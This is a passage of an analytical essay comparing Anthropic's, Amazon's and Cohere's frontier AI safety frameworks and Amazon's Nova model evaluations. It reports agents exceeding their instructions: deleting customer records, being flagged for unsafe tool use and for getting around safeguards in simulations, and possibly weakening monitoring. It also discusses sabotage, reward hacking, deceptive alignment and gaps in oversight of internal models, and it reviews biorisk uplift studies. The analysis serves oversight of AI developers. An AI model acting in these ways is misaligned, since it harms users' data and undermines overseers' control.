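Others dispute how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's assessors were confident that growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively put AI's share at about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. Once he allows for those extra chips, AI's share falls below half. This seems a fair objection to the 80% figure, but it doesn't make the acceleration smaller. On his account, AI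 is also still the reason the company would want the chips.

The cause of a speed-up matters under Anthropic's current threshold. As Cotra summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, though not necessarily replacing anyone, rather than from more computing power or other resources.

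On 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later it filed another amendment and announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had just published a safety document judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the safety document assessed a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

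Amazon could not easily make a statement like Anthropic's under its framework, because the framework's thresholds apply to one model at a time. If several models together doubled the pace of Amazon's research, but none could replace a researcher, testing each model separately would not show the speedup.

In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. This criticism applies at least as well to Amazon, whose threshold covers only full automation. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

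On the public evidence, full automation had not arrived by then. METR found faster progress at a company that still relied on human researchers, and Anthropic based its announcement on its expectations and overall pace, not on a model that could work without human researchers. Neither is evidence that any model had crossed Amazon's threshold.

It might not take long, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. If that is roughly right, a developer using Amazon's threshold would first have to act near the end of the process, after most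 of the acceleration had happened.

### What Amazon means by alignment training

Amazon's list of safeguards includes "alignment training", a name that suggests it deals with misalignment directly. Amazon describes it as a set of automated methods for meeting its design objectives in each of its eight areas of responsible AI, which include safety and security. The two techniques are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, and learning with human feedback, which trains it to produce more of the kind of answers people prefer when they compare or rate them. Experts in each subject help supply the training data.

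These standard techniques do reduce misalignment in the everyday sense. A model trained on good examples is less likely to delete a customer database when someone asks it to clear the error messages, provided the examples include a similar case. But Amazon's list is mostly about protecting an already aligned model from attackers. Its input filters look for prompts that "attempt to bypass the core model alignment", such as a request disguised to get past the model's refusals. Another safeguard makes a model resistant to malicious fine-tuning by customers, which would undo Amazon's training.

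In October 2025 Amazon answered a questionnaire on AI safety practices under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, as Microsoft had done that April. Amazon said it adjusts its models to increase their alignment with "our design goals", and tunes its safety filters, including one that blocks profanity, for the same purpose. A profanity filter sits outside the model, so it changes what the customer sees but not what the model is trying to do. For Amazon, then, alignment describes how well the whole product's output matches its design goals, whereas a researcher worried about deceptive alignment wants to know whether the model would behave the same way if nobody were checking.

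Alignment training of this kind could also make that question harder to answer. People rate the answers they can see, so a model with an unintended aim would get good ratings if it gave answers people like, and neither the training nor the filters would detect a problem. Amazon's safeguards evaluation, run after protections are added, is meant to establish whether they adequately reduce the risk, for example by preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Amazon does not mention testing whether a model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching.

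### A gate on public release

Amazon promises that a model that crosses a threshold "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". Its testers measure the model's maximum capabilities, add safeguards, and test again. Amazon holds the model back until the safeguards are good enough. The head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and the legal department receive a report, and senior leadership approves the safeguards and makes the final launch decision.

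The wording is less clear about models that stay inside the company. Amazon sometimes writes that it will not deploy the model, which could include internal use, and sometimes that it will not deploy or release it publicly. It never defines deployment. Amazon does promise to evaluate models during training as well as before release, and to apply safety and security measures as soon as it determines that a model has reached a threshold. The framework therefore partly covers internal models, and their weights would still be well protected against theft.

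Amazon describes its safety measures as designed to prevent people from drawing out the dangerous ability "following deployment of the model". That makes sense for a model with knowledge of nerve agents, because almost nobody at Amazon needs it to discuss them, but not for a model that can do AI research, because Amazon's own researchers would want to draw out that ability.

If Amazon trained such a model and chose never to sell it, the company could run thousands of copies on its own servers, each proposing changes to the next model. The framework's release requirements would not apply because Amazon would not be releasing the model. Nor would the framework require Amazon to restrict what the copies could access, have people review their work, or slow down. Amazon would test the next model before releasing it, but by then the first model would have finished its research.

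A company might well keep a model that can automate AI research to itself, since the model would be worth more as a researcher than as a product. This ability is therefore the one most likely to be used in-house, but Amazon's firmest promise is about public release. Amazon also did not promise to stop development, whereas Microsoft did for risks it could not mitigate. In Seoul, both companies had agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, but Amazon's framework includes only the commitment not to deploy.

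Amazon's general security rules would still give some protection. According to the framework's appendix, Amazon gives employees the least access they need, monitors how they use it for unusual patterns, requires a second person to approve every change to its code, and can quickly reverse a faulty software update. If an AI agent working under an engineer's login tried to weaken a monitoring system, the second person might notice. But Amazon wrote these rules with dishonest employees and intruders in mind, and the framework doesn't address cases where one agent writes the code and another approves it.

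### METR's feedback and the promised yearly review

Amazon thanks METR in the framework for feedback during its development. This does not mean that METR endorsed the framework, and Amazon does not explain what METR suggested or which suggestions it took. METR also lists Amazon on its website among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and Amazon brought METR in to evaluate automated AI research when it tested its Nova Premier model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes this testing as the first comprehensive evaluation of the model under the framework.

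Amazon called the framework a living document and promised to revisit it at least once a year, updating it "as necessary". Its October 2025 answers to the G7 questionnaire still linked to the February file. The first yearly review was due in February 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published a revised version by December 2026, though it may have carried out the review and decided that nothing needed to change.

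## Cohere's framework, February 2025: observed harms before possible catastrophes

Microsoft and Amazon tracked different dangerous abilities, but Cohere tracked none. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* sets no capability thresholds. It mentions nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication only to explain why the company concentrates on other things. In the post that launched the framework on 11 February 2025, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and would deal with the practical problems businesses and governments already face when using AI.

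Cohere's approach was unusual among the twelve companies METR compared in December 2025. METR looked for nine elements that frontier frameworks tend to share and found four in Cohere's: security for the model weights, safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updates. Cohere was the only company that stated no condition for halting either deployment or development.

Microsoft and Amazon left misalignment off their lists without explaining why, whereas Cohere argued against planning around catastrophic capabilities at all and cited a paper in support.

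### Three principles and two kinds of harm

The launch post sets out three principles. Cohere focuses on "evidenced" risks, meaning known, measured or observable ones. It assesses each risk in the context where it and its customers use the model. It also manages risk "holistically", which means safety and security work continues throughout a model's development.

The principle about context reflects what Cohere sells. Its customers are businesses, and many run its models on their own servers to summarise contracts, search company policies or answer customers' questions. A model that summarises leases inside a law firm has a small number of known users and a narrow task. In a public chatbot, the same model would have millions of unknown users, and Cohere accepts that its risk assessment would then be different.

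The principle about evidence excludes the most risks, but its wording is loose. The launch post uses the word "measured", while the framework uses "known, measurable, or observable today". A risk can be measurable before anyone has measured it or been hurt by it. Microsoft's autonomy levels are based on the idea that testers can measure how many hours of work a model can do alone. If they can, autonomy is measurable today, and Cohere's wording would include it.

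Cohere sorts risks from a model's abilities into two categories. Malicious use means using the model to do harm, such as by writing material for cybercrime. Harmful outputs occur in ordinary use, when nobody intends harm. Cohere's example is an inaccurate answer that hurts a person or a group. The framework also lists attacks on the systems around the model, including theft of the model, poisoned training data and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read).

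Unlike Amazon, whose definition of a threshold assumes that somebody misuses the model, Cohere devotes half of its scheme, the harmful outputs category, to harm that happens without misuse. The office manager's agent caused this kind of harm when it deleted four hundred customer records.

To show how it weighs harms, Cohere gives four examples and rates each for likelihood and severity in a business setting.

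| Possible harm | Cohere's example | Intent | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Prompting a writing assistant to produce it | Malicious | Low | Very high |
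| Malware | Prompting a model for code that could spread malware | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates discrimination as likely because a large body of research documents it, and as severe because an applicant may be denied a job and whole groups may be disadvantaged if many employers use the same tool. It rates the two malicious harms as unlikely because employers normally control what staff may do with company software.

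The ratings are illustrative, and Cohere gives no rule for turning them into a decision about release. But Cohere doesn't leave a harm out of the table merely because it is unlikely. It includes child sexual abuse material, which it considers unlikely in a business setting, because the harm would be so grave. By the same reasoning, a small chance that people lose control of an AI system would also belong in the table, unless that chance were too small or too poorly understood to rate.

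The table could also include a milder row, which would be even easier to write. The harm would be the loss of company records, and the example would be an AI agent that deletes them when asked to clear error messages. The intent would be listed as unintentional. Likelihood might be low to medium and severity medium to high, depending on whether the company keeps backups. Cohere seems to have left out such a row because it was thinking of a model as something that produces text or code for a person to use, as in all four of the table's examples.

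### Excessive agency

Cohere comes closest to misalignment with the phrase "excessive agency", a security term for a system given too much power to act. It lists this among the key risks both when a customer is running a model and when someone is fine-tuning it further, but does not define it.

The term "excessive agency" fits the office manager's case quite well. Her agent needed to correct faulty entries, but its login also let it delete whole records. A security engineer would have removed its permission to delete, and the four hundred customers' records would have survived whatever goal the agent was acting on. An advantage of the security approach is that it can limit a model's actions without anyone having to work out the model's inclinations.

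However, some jobs need the dangerous permission. If the manager wants an agent to remove duplicate customer records, the agent has to be able to delete records, and narrowing its permissions can't ensure that it deletes the right ones. Cohere does not mention any test of how a model behaves when it has the power to do damage. Narrowing permissions also wouldn't help much if an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions came from its training, because each of Cohere's customers would have to guard against the same fault separately.

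The safeguards Cohere lists beside the term mostly screen a model's outputs. They include blocklists, classifiers that look for unsafe outputs, and human review. The main exception is a set of "air-gapped" safeguards, which isolate environments from one another so that a model or an intruder can't make unintended network calls. These would hinder an agent that tried to reach systems outside its job, although Cohere lists them as protection against leaks of sensitive data.

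Cohere also cannot always see what agents do. It monitors for abuse where it has "direct visibility" into the use of its models, but in a fully private deployment it has no access to the customer's data or computers, so the customer has to do the monitoring. If an agent misbehaves inside a bank's private deployment, Cohere will learn of it only if the bank notices and reports it. This is awkward for a company that wants to concentrate on observed risks, because private deployment is its most secure product and the one it can observe least.

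### The argument against capability thresholds

Cohere's argument comes in the part of the framework about assurance, meaning the tests and other checks that give confidence in a model's safety. It describes companies that set thresholds for risks "speculated to arise" once a model can, for example, do research on its own or help with biological weapons. Set out in steps, its case for a different approach is roughly this:

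1. Studies of whether models will gain such abilities, and whether real harm would follow, are immature in their methods and not very transparent.
2. Many of them lack a clear threat model, a step-by-step account of who would do what to bring the harm about.
3. Biorisk research illustrates both faults. It covers access to information but leaves out the rest of the chain that leads to an attack, and it does not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.
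4. A company should decide whether a model is safe enough to sell by looking at risks it can know, measure or observe today.

Cohere bases its release decisions on present harms and sets no thresholds for catastrophic abilities. It acknowledges that long-term risks are important to consider and calls for better methods of assessing them.

The first three steps are claims about the state of research, which other research can confirm or overturn, but the last is a policy, and most of the conclusion depends on it. Someone could accept every criticism of the studies and still think a company should test for potentially catastrophic abilities because nobody has good studies yet. Cohere describes the policy as its approach and doesn't defend it further.

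For its claim about biology, Cohere links to a single paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Three of its thirteen authors, including the first and the last, worked at Cohere or its research laboratory. The others came from universities such as Stanford, MIT and Cambridge, from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, and from Mistral AI, a competitor, so the paper is only partly an in-house source.

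Peppin and colleagues reviewed two ways in which AI might make a biological attack more likely. Language models might help an attacker find information and plan, and specialised models trained on biological data might help to design something harmful. For language models they found four studies:

- In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that the chatbots might make dangerous agents more accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet.
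- RAND, an American research institute, put 45 people into teams and randomly gave some of the teams a language model as well as the internet. Expert scores for their plans did not differ significantly.
- OpenAI did a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and found no statistically significant uplift.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing the number of participants or the full method.

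Three of the four did compare a language model with the internet, so Cohere's complaint that the research fails to make this comparison systematically is a poor summary of the paper it links to. The paper reports that the comparisons already made had not found a significant effect, which would have supported Cohere's argument better.

The complaint about the missing steps is more accurate. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking help with information to success in the later steps. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate threat.

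But they also wrote that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible", and called for continual assessment of each new generation of advanced models, particularly those trained on biological data. Cohere's framework includes the criticism of the evidence but omits this advice. Cohere could reply that the paper recommends concentrating on specialised biological models instead of every general-purpose one, and that it sells models for office work. That would be a reasonable ground for testing less, but the framework doesn't promise any testing for biological risk.

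### What later experiments found about biology

A year after Cohere published its framework, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the kind of study Cohere had asked for. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a working laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone attempted tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus, with no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a short course on using AI.

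Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The trial gives Cohere some support because it covered the practical steps that earlier studies had left out, properly compared AI with the internet, and found that models with strong scores on biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

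The support is limited, though, because so few people succeeded that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The participants with AI also did better on some partial measures. They got further through the steps of most tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from somewhat harmful to 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

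The models have also improved since. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that need no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique were therefore caused by the models' wrong advice, and a repeat of the trial might have a different result.

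On computer-based work the effect was already large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the question sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study covers Cohere's internet comparison but not the laboratory steps.

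The main dispute now is how much reassurance to take from those steps. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. All three work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as does Rodriguez, and several of Zhang's co-authors worked there too. Much of the evidence against Cohere's position therefore comes from one group of specialists, who are likely to know the subject well but also have a settled view of it.

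According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons, but not the higher one, for novel weapons. The lower threshold resembles the weapons threshold in the company's 2024 policy, and Anthropic had already judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had reached it.

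These decisions count against Cohere's position, but they don't measure a model's abilities the way a trial does. A company may "treat" a model as having an ability only because it can't rule the ability out, which was enough to trigger safeguards under Anthropic's 2024 policy. A developer that uses this standard will deliberately treat its threshold as crossed well before a trial with novices produces a significant result.

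There is also evidence of attempts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five cases and notes that no law required the company to act. The cases involved trained scientists, not novices, and research that might have supported a weapon falls far short of an attack. But Cohere's test was whether a risk is known, measured or observable, and Anthropic has now observed worrying uses of its models.

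Cohere's reading of the biology evidence was defensible when it published its framework. The controlled studies had found little, and the one laboratory trial since then has not overturned that. By late 2026, however, the risk was much harder to call speculative because of large effects on computer-based tasks, a major developer's use of special safeguards, and known mistakes in the models that produced the reassuring result.

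### Do doubts about biology carry over to misalignment?

Cohere lists autonomy and self-replication alongside weapons among the risks that other companies plan for, but it gives evidence only about biology. Its argument applies to all of these risks only if misalignment research has the same faults that Cohere finds in biorisk research.

The complaint about immature methods does apply here, because in February 2025 researchers were still working out how to test a model's tendencies. The complaint about unclear threat models also has some force for extreme scenarios, in which people permanently lose control of an AI system, because the accounts of how this would happen contain many uncertain steps.

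The complaint about missing steps applies poorly to AI agents. Knowing how to grow a pathogen harms nobody until someone with a laboratory grows and releases it, so a study of information alone covers only the first steps toward harm. An AI agent with a login to the customer database can do damage directly, without materials, equipment, manual skill or a human accomplice who might back out. The number of steps between a model's error and the damage depends mainly on what the customer has connected the model to.

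Like Microsoft's comparison with existing tools, the internet comparison suits a chatbot that gives advice but not an agent that deletes records itself.

For everyday misalignment, Cohere's objections mostly fail by its own standards. The threat model is short and clear, and a developer can measure the behaviour by giving agents realistic tasks and counting the actions they take without being asked. By late 2026, developers had also reported incidents from their own agents. Cohere has a better case on catastrophic misalignment, where the evidence is thinner.

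Even there, weak evidence is a poor reason for leaving a risk out. A hospital without good data on how often a new infusion pump fails would test the pump, or keep it away from the sickest patients until it knew more. Cohere's policy comes close to treating an unknown probability as zero, since a risk that doesn't meet its standard of evidence gets no safeguard, threshold or promise of testing. Yet testing is how Cohere would get that evidence, and the company that built a model is usually best placed to test it before release.

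One argument for the policy is that Cohere is a small company, and doubtful tests of self-replication would take staff time away from checking whether CV summaries disadvantage women, a problem that affects people now. Another is that no company could finish planning for every imaginable catastrophe.

These are reasons for spending less on uncertain risks, perhaps a good deal less. They would be consistent with a short commitment, such as running a few public tests of dangerous abilities on each major model and investigating further if a score jumped. Cohere had also promised in Seoul that its framework would be "focused on severe risks". Microsoft and Amazon use their frameworks for the extreme cases and leave hiring discrimination to their other policies. Cohere's framework focuses on harms like hiring discrimination instead, and it doesn't point to any other Cohere policy that covers the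 extreme cases.

### "No significant regressions"

After a final round of tests, Cohere's chief scientist decides, with authority from the chief executive, whether a model is safe enough to release. Instead of using capability thresholds, Cohere considers a model ready when the tests show "no significant regressions", meaning no significantly worse results than the versions it has already launched. It calls this its "bright line" for what is acceptable. The tests include standard benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in the text a model writes, along with Cohere's own evaluations and penetration tests of the software that holds the model.

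The rule has the advantage of applying to every significant release, however weak the model, whereas a threshold has no effect until a model reaches it. Where Cohere publishes its scores, outsiders can also check whether a new version is worse than the previous one. And because Cohere measures needless refusals as well as harmful answers, it can't easily improve one score by worsening the other.

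The difficulty is that Cohere does not define "significant". Suppose it tests a model on 10,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name, and the model summarises 2,000 of the pairs unequally. The next version does so for 2,020, which is 1% worse. If Cohere drew a fresh set of pairs each time, chance alone would typically shift the count by about 40, so nobody could call an increase of 20 significant. Cohere would then launch the model and compare the next version against the new baseline of 2,020.

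If the same thing happens at each of ten releases, the count rises by 1% each time, reaching 2,000 × 1.01¹⁰, or about 2,209. The model is then roughly 10% worse than the original, a difference far too large to be due to chance, even though it has passed every check.

A careful company could avoid this. Cohere compares a new model with its previously launched "versions", and if that means all of them, the comparison with the first would expose the drift. Cohere also writes that it tracks the results of its red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) over time. But the framework doesn't state which earlier version is the baseline, and a company would naturally compare a new model with the one it replaces.

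Even with a fixed baseline, the rule has no absolute standard. In the example, the first model treated a fifth of the pairs unequally, and Cohere could indefinitely keep selling models that did the same. "Acceptable" means about as good as what the company has already sold. That standard may be tolerable for harms that customers have experienced and can judge, but it doesn't test whether the starting point was tolerable.

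The rule also leaves out growing capability, which the other frameworks were mainly meant to catch. For example, an old model might refuse 98 of 100 requests for malware and write code that doesn't work for the other two. A new model might also refuse 98 but write code that works very well for the other two. The refusal score hasn't changed, so there is no regression, but the new model is much more dangerous. Cohere would notice only if it also scored how good the harmful answers were, and a company whose framework has no thresholds for dangerous abilities has little reason to do so.

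The same problem affects misalignment. Suppose an agent does something its user didn't want once in every thousand steps. An old model that can manage only ten-step jobs will finish about 99% of them without an unwanted action. A new model with the same error rate can work for a thousand steps without help, but it will finish only about 37% of thousand-step jobs (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) without one. An unwanted action during a job has therefore gone from rare to more likely than not, even though the rate per step is the same.

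Cohere could test whole jobs instead of single steps, but it would still have no baseline for the new model, because the old model could not do thousand-step jobs. A rule that compares each model with its predecessor is least useful when a model can do something its predecessor could not, which is also when a new kind of harm is most likely to appear.

### Since February 2025

Cohere called the document the first published version of its framework and promised to update it as practices developed. *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025), a July post announcing that Cohere intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, still cited the February framework as the description of the company's approach. No later version appears to have come out by December 2026.

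## Amazon's tests of its own models, 2025 to 2026

Amazon promises in its framework to test its models for dangerous abilities; Cohere's framework has no such promise. Amazon has published results for two models, Nova Premier in July 2025 and Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. Its responsible AI staff tested both models against the framework's three thresholds and declared them safe for public release.

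In the Nova Premier report, Krishna and colleagues gave a broader reason for testing models on AI research than Amazon's framework had. They warned that models might improve one another with little human oversight, and that such cycles, "if misaligned", could lead to "covert sabotage". The framework didn't name this danger, but Amazon's tests partly reflect the concern.

### Nova Premier's research tasks

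The main test of AI research was RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended engineering tasks in machine learning. Each task comes with partly finished code, a limited computing budget and a goal. The model works alone in a sealed-off environment, where it edits the code, runs a scoring program and tries again. Krishna and colleagues described three of the tasks:

- The testers corrupted the part of a language model that turns words into numbers, and asked Nova Premier to restore the model's accuracy. It worked out the damaged model's dimensions from a series of error messages and rebuilt the missing part, but what it submitted crashed during scoring.
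- Nova Premier had to speed up a training run on four high-end chips without changing the result. It found sensible settings to adjust, such as the number of examples the chips process at once. Krishna and colleagues gave no final time.
- Nova Premier had to rebuild a model using only a short list of permitted operations, while keeping its error low. After several crashes it produced a working version, with an error about the same as that of the model it had started from.

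METR designed RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts, but Krishna and colleagues published Nova Premier's results without any human results, a time limit or an overall score. They described what went well and badly on each task, and from this concluded that the model could not combine the skills it showed into a complete research project.

This is an inability argument, and it's convincing when a model is this far from the threshold. A model that can't hand in a working repair is not going to replace a laboratory's staff. But Amazon didn't say what result would have worried it. If the next model completed two of the three tasks, readers couldn't tell from the report how much closer it had come to the threshold.

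As an outside check, METR staff read the full transcripts of six tasks and rescored the submissions by hand, after removing effects of the software around the model. Every solution either didn't work or did materially worse than the reference solution. They saw no sign that the model was hiding abilities behind refusals, and thought that more runs would almost certainly confirm the result. METR was blunter than Amazon, whose staff wrote of the crashed submission that the model had "prioritized rapid iteration over exhaustive debugging".

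### Simulations that tested behaviour

Amazon came much closer to testing for misalignment in a set of simulations. In each of 100 rounds, one AI model invented a scenario in a field such as cybersecurity or data science. Several copies of Nova Premier then cooperated or competed to reach a research goal. Each copy had its own role, saw only part of the situation and could use realistic software tools. A panel of AI judges scored the copies from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe), looking for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards, and disregard for the scenario's limits.

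The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's copies for review and raised flags in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 17.4% and 33% for the previous model, Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues attributed the rise to Nova Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions, which makes it more likely to do things that attract a flag. That may well be right, since a model that attempts more has more chances to break a rule. But customers would still get the extra rule-breaking, because they buy the newer model so that it can attempt more.

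Amazon's staff reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed the framework's thresholds. They could hardly have found otherwise, because the tests measured how the model tends to behave, while the AI research threshold depends on whether a model can automate all the work of building frontier models. A copy of the model could ignore every limit in every scenario and still fall below that threshold.

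The figures aren't rates of actual misbehaviour, because a flag only marks a case for closer review, the scenarios were meant to provoke misbehaviour, and Krishna and colleagues didn't publish how many flags the reviewers upheld. Still, Amazon should have to find out why when the rate nearly doubles from one model to the next, and its framework doesn't require this. Cohere's rule against "significant regressions" might have required an investigation if Cohere had run the same test.

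METR also examined logs from simulated high-stakes research projects and saw no early signs of sabotage, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) or strategic deception. This is consistent with the judges' flags, because a careless model can misuse a tool without deceiving anybody. But Amazon's filters were running during these trials, so METR recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off, in case the filters had made the model look weaker or better behaved than it was. Krishna and colleagues reported neither a repeat nor a test of whether Nova Premier could tell that the scenarios were artificial.

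### Nova 2.0 Lite

Six months later, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite, the same three tasks in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They again published no scores, time limits or comparison with people. In the repair task, the model copied weights from an undamaged model into the damaged one without checking that their dimensions matched, and the attempt failed. By trial and error, it found a valid way to speed up the training run. In the third task, it designed a series of increasingly elaborate models but overlooked the need to train them.

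The model seems to have done better than Nova Premier on the training run and worse on the other two tasks, though written descriptions are a poor basis for comparison. The verdict was the same as for Nova Premier. The testers found strong basic skills in changing and debugging code, but no sign that the model could run a dangerous research project by itself.

The results no longer include tests of behaviour. The introduction lists "multi-agent stress tests" among the methods, but the report contains no findings from them, and no tests of deception, sabotage, evasion of oversight or behaviour under evaluation. Amazon had good reason to run such tests on this model, because a custom version of it powers Nova Act, Amazon's product for building agents that operate software through the ordinary user interface. Krishna and colleagues wrote that their evaluations are also indicative of the model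 behind Nova Act. Nova Act customers can learn from those evaluations that the model won't replace Amazon's researchers, but the report has no data on how often it exceeds its instructions.

METR's one-paragraph statement on Nova 2.0 Lite covers only the model's abilities. METR believed that the model had not crossed the threshold, based mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out what a model can do.

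Amazon's framework is vague about internal use, but Amazon gave METR enough information to put an upper limit on the time between the start of internal use and public release. METR evidently thought this delay was worth checking, though its statement doesn't give its length.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both stayed below Amazon's weapons and cyberattack thresholds. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, put 120 biology questions to Nova Premier. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as questions it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the weapons threshold. In a study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants, Nemesys found meaningful uplift for radiological weapons, though not enough to cross the threshold. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters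 and monitoring. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, Nova Premier solved one without help, the same as Nova Pro, and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four.

Krishna and colleagues suggested that Nova Premier left several hacking challenges unfinished because of its safety training, and in one case a content filter stopped it before it could write a working attack. They presented this as good news, which it is for customers using the model through Amazon, but it undermines a test meant to measure the model's maximum abilities. If training and filters caused some of the failures, someone who removed those safeguards would have a more capable model than the score suggests.

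### Ergo and its scores

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and agentic work, with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter its parameters (Amazon, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon's own licence for the model is generous but not open source. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at any moment.

Amazon's launch post includes several scores relevant to autonomy. Ultra Long Horizon is an internal set of very long tasks. Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and FrontierML are public benchmarks, with FrontierML listed under science and machine learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the other two models in the table are closed.

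| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 6.4 |

Ergo matches the best models on DeepSWE but is far behind them on the longest tasks. It is well ahead of GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, on everything except DeepSWE, where the gap is small. Amazon says Ergo can carry out long tasks on its own, checking its work and stopping when it has finished. In one demonstration, it wrote a complete chess program with a computer opponent from a 31-word prompt, with no further human input.

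These results don't put Ergo near Amazon's threshold for automated AI research. Even Claude Fable 5.2, which scores more than twice as high on FrontierML, is not known to have crossed it. How Ergo would rate on Microsoft's scale is less clear. A programmer might need several days to write a chess program with every rule correct. Microsoft would rate a model high, and require extra safeguards, if it could do a range of such work while fixing its own complex errors.

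Amazon's framework covers the frontier models that the company develops, and Amazon's launch post calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model". If that label is taken at face value, Amazon had to test Ergo against all three thresholds before releasing it. Whether Ergo counts as a frontier model is open to question, though. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI, and KIberblick reports that the Amazon executive Peter DeSantis concedes that Ergo doesn't match the best closed models.

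Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards, so the release also implies that Amazon judged either that Ergo was below all three thresholds or that its safeguards would hold after release. An outsider can't tell which from the release alone. It would be easy to believe that Ergo is below the threshold for AI research, but harder to accept without evidence that it is below the one for cyberattacks. Ergo is a programming model, and finding a flaw in code takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

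### What open weights take away

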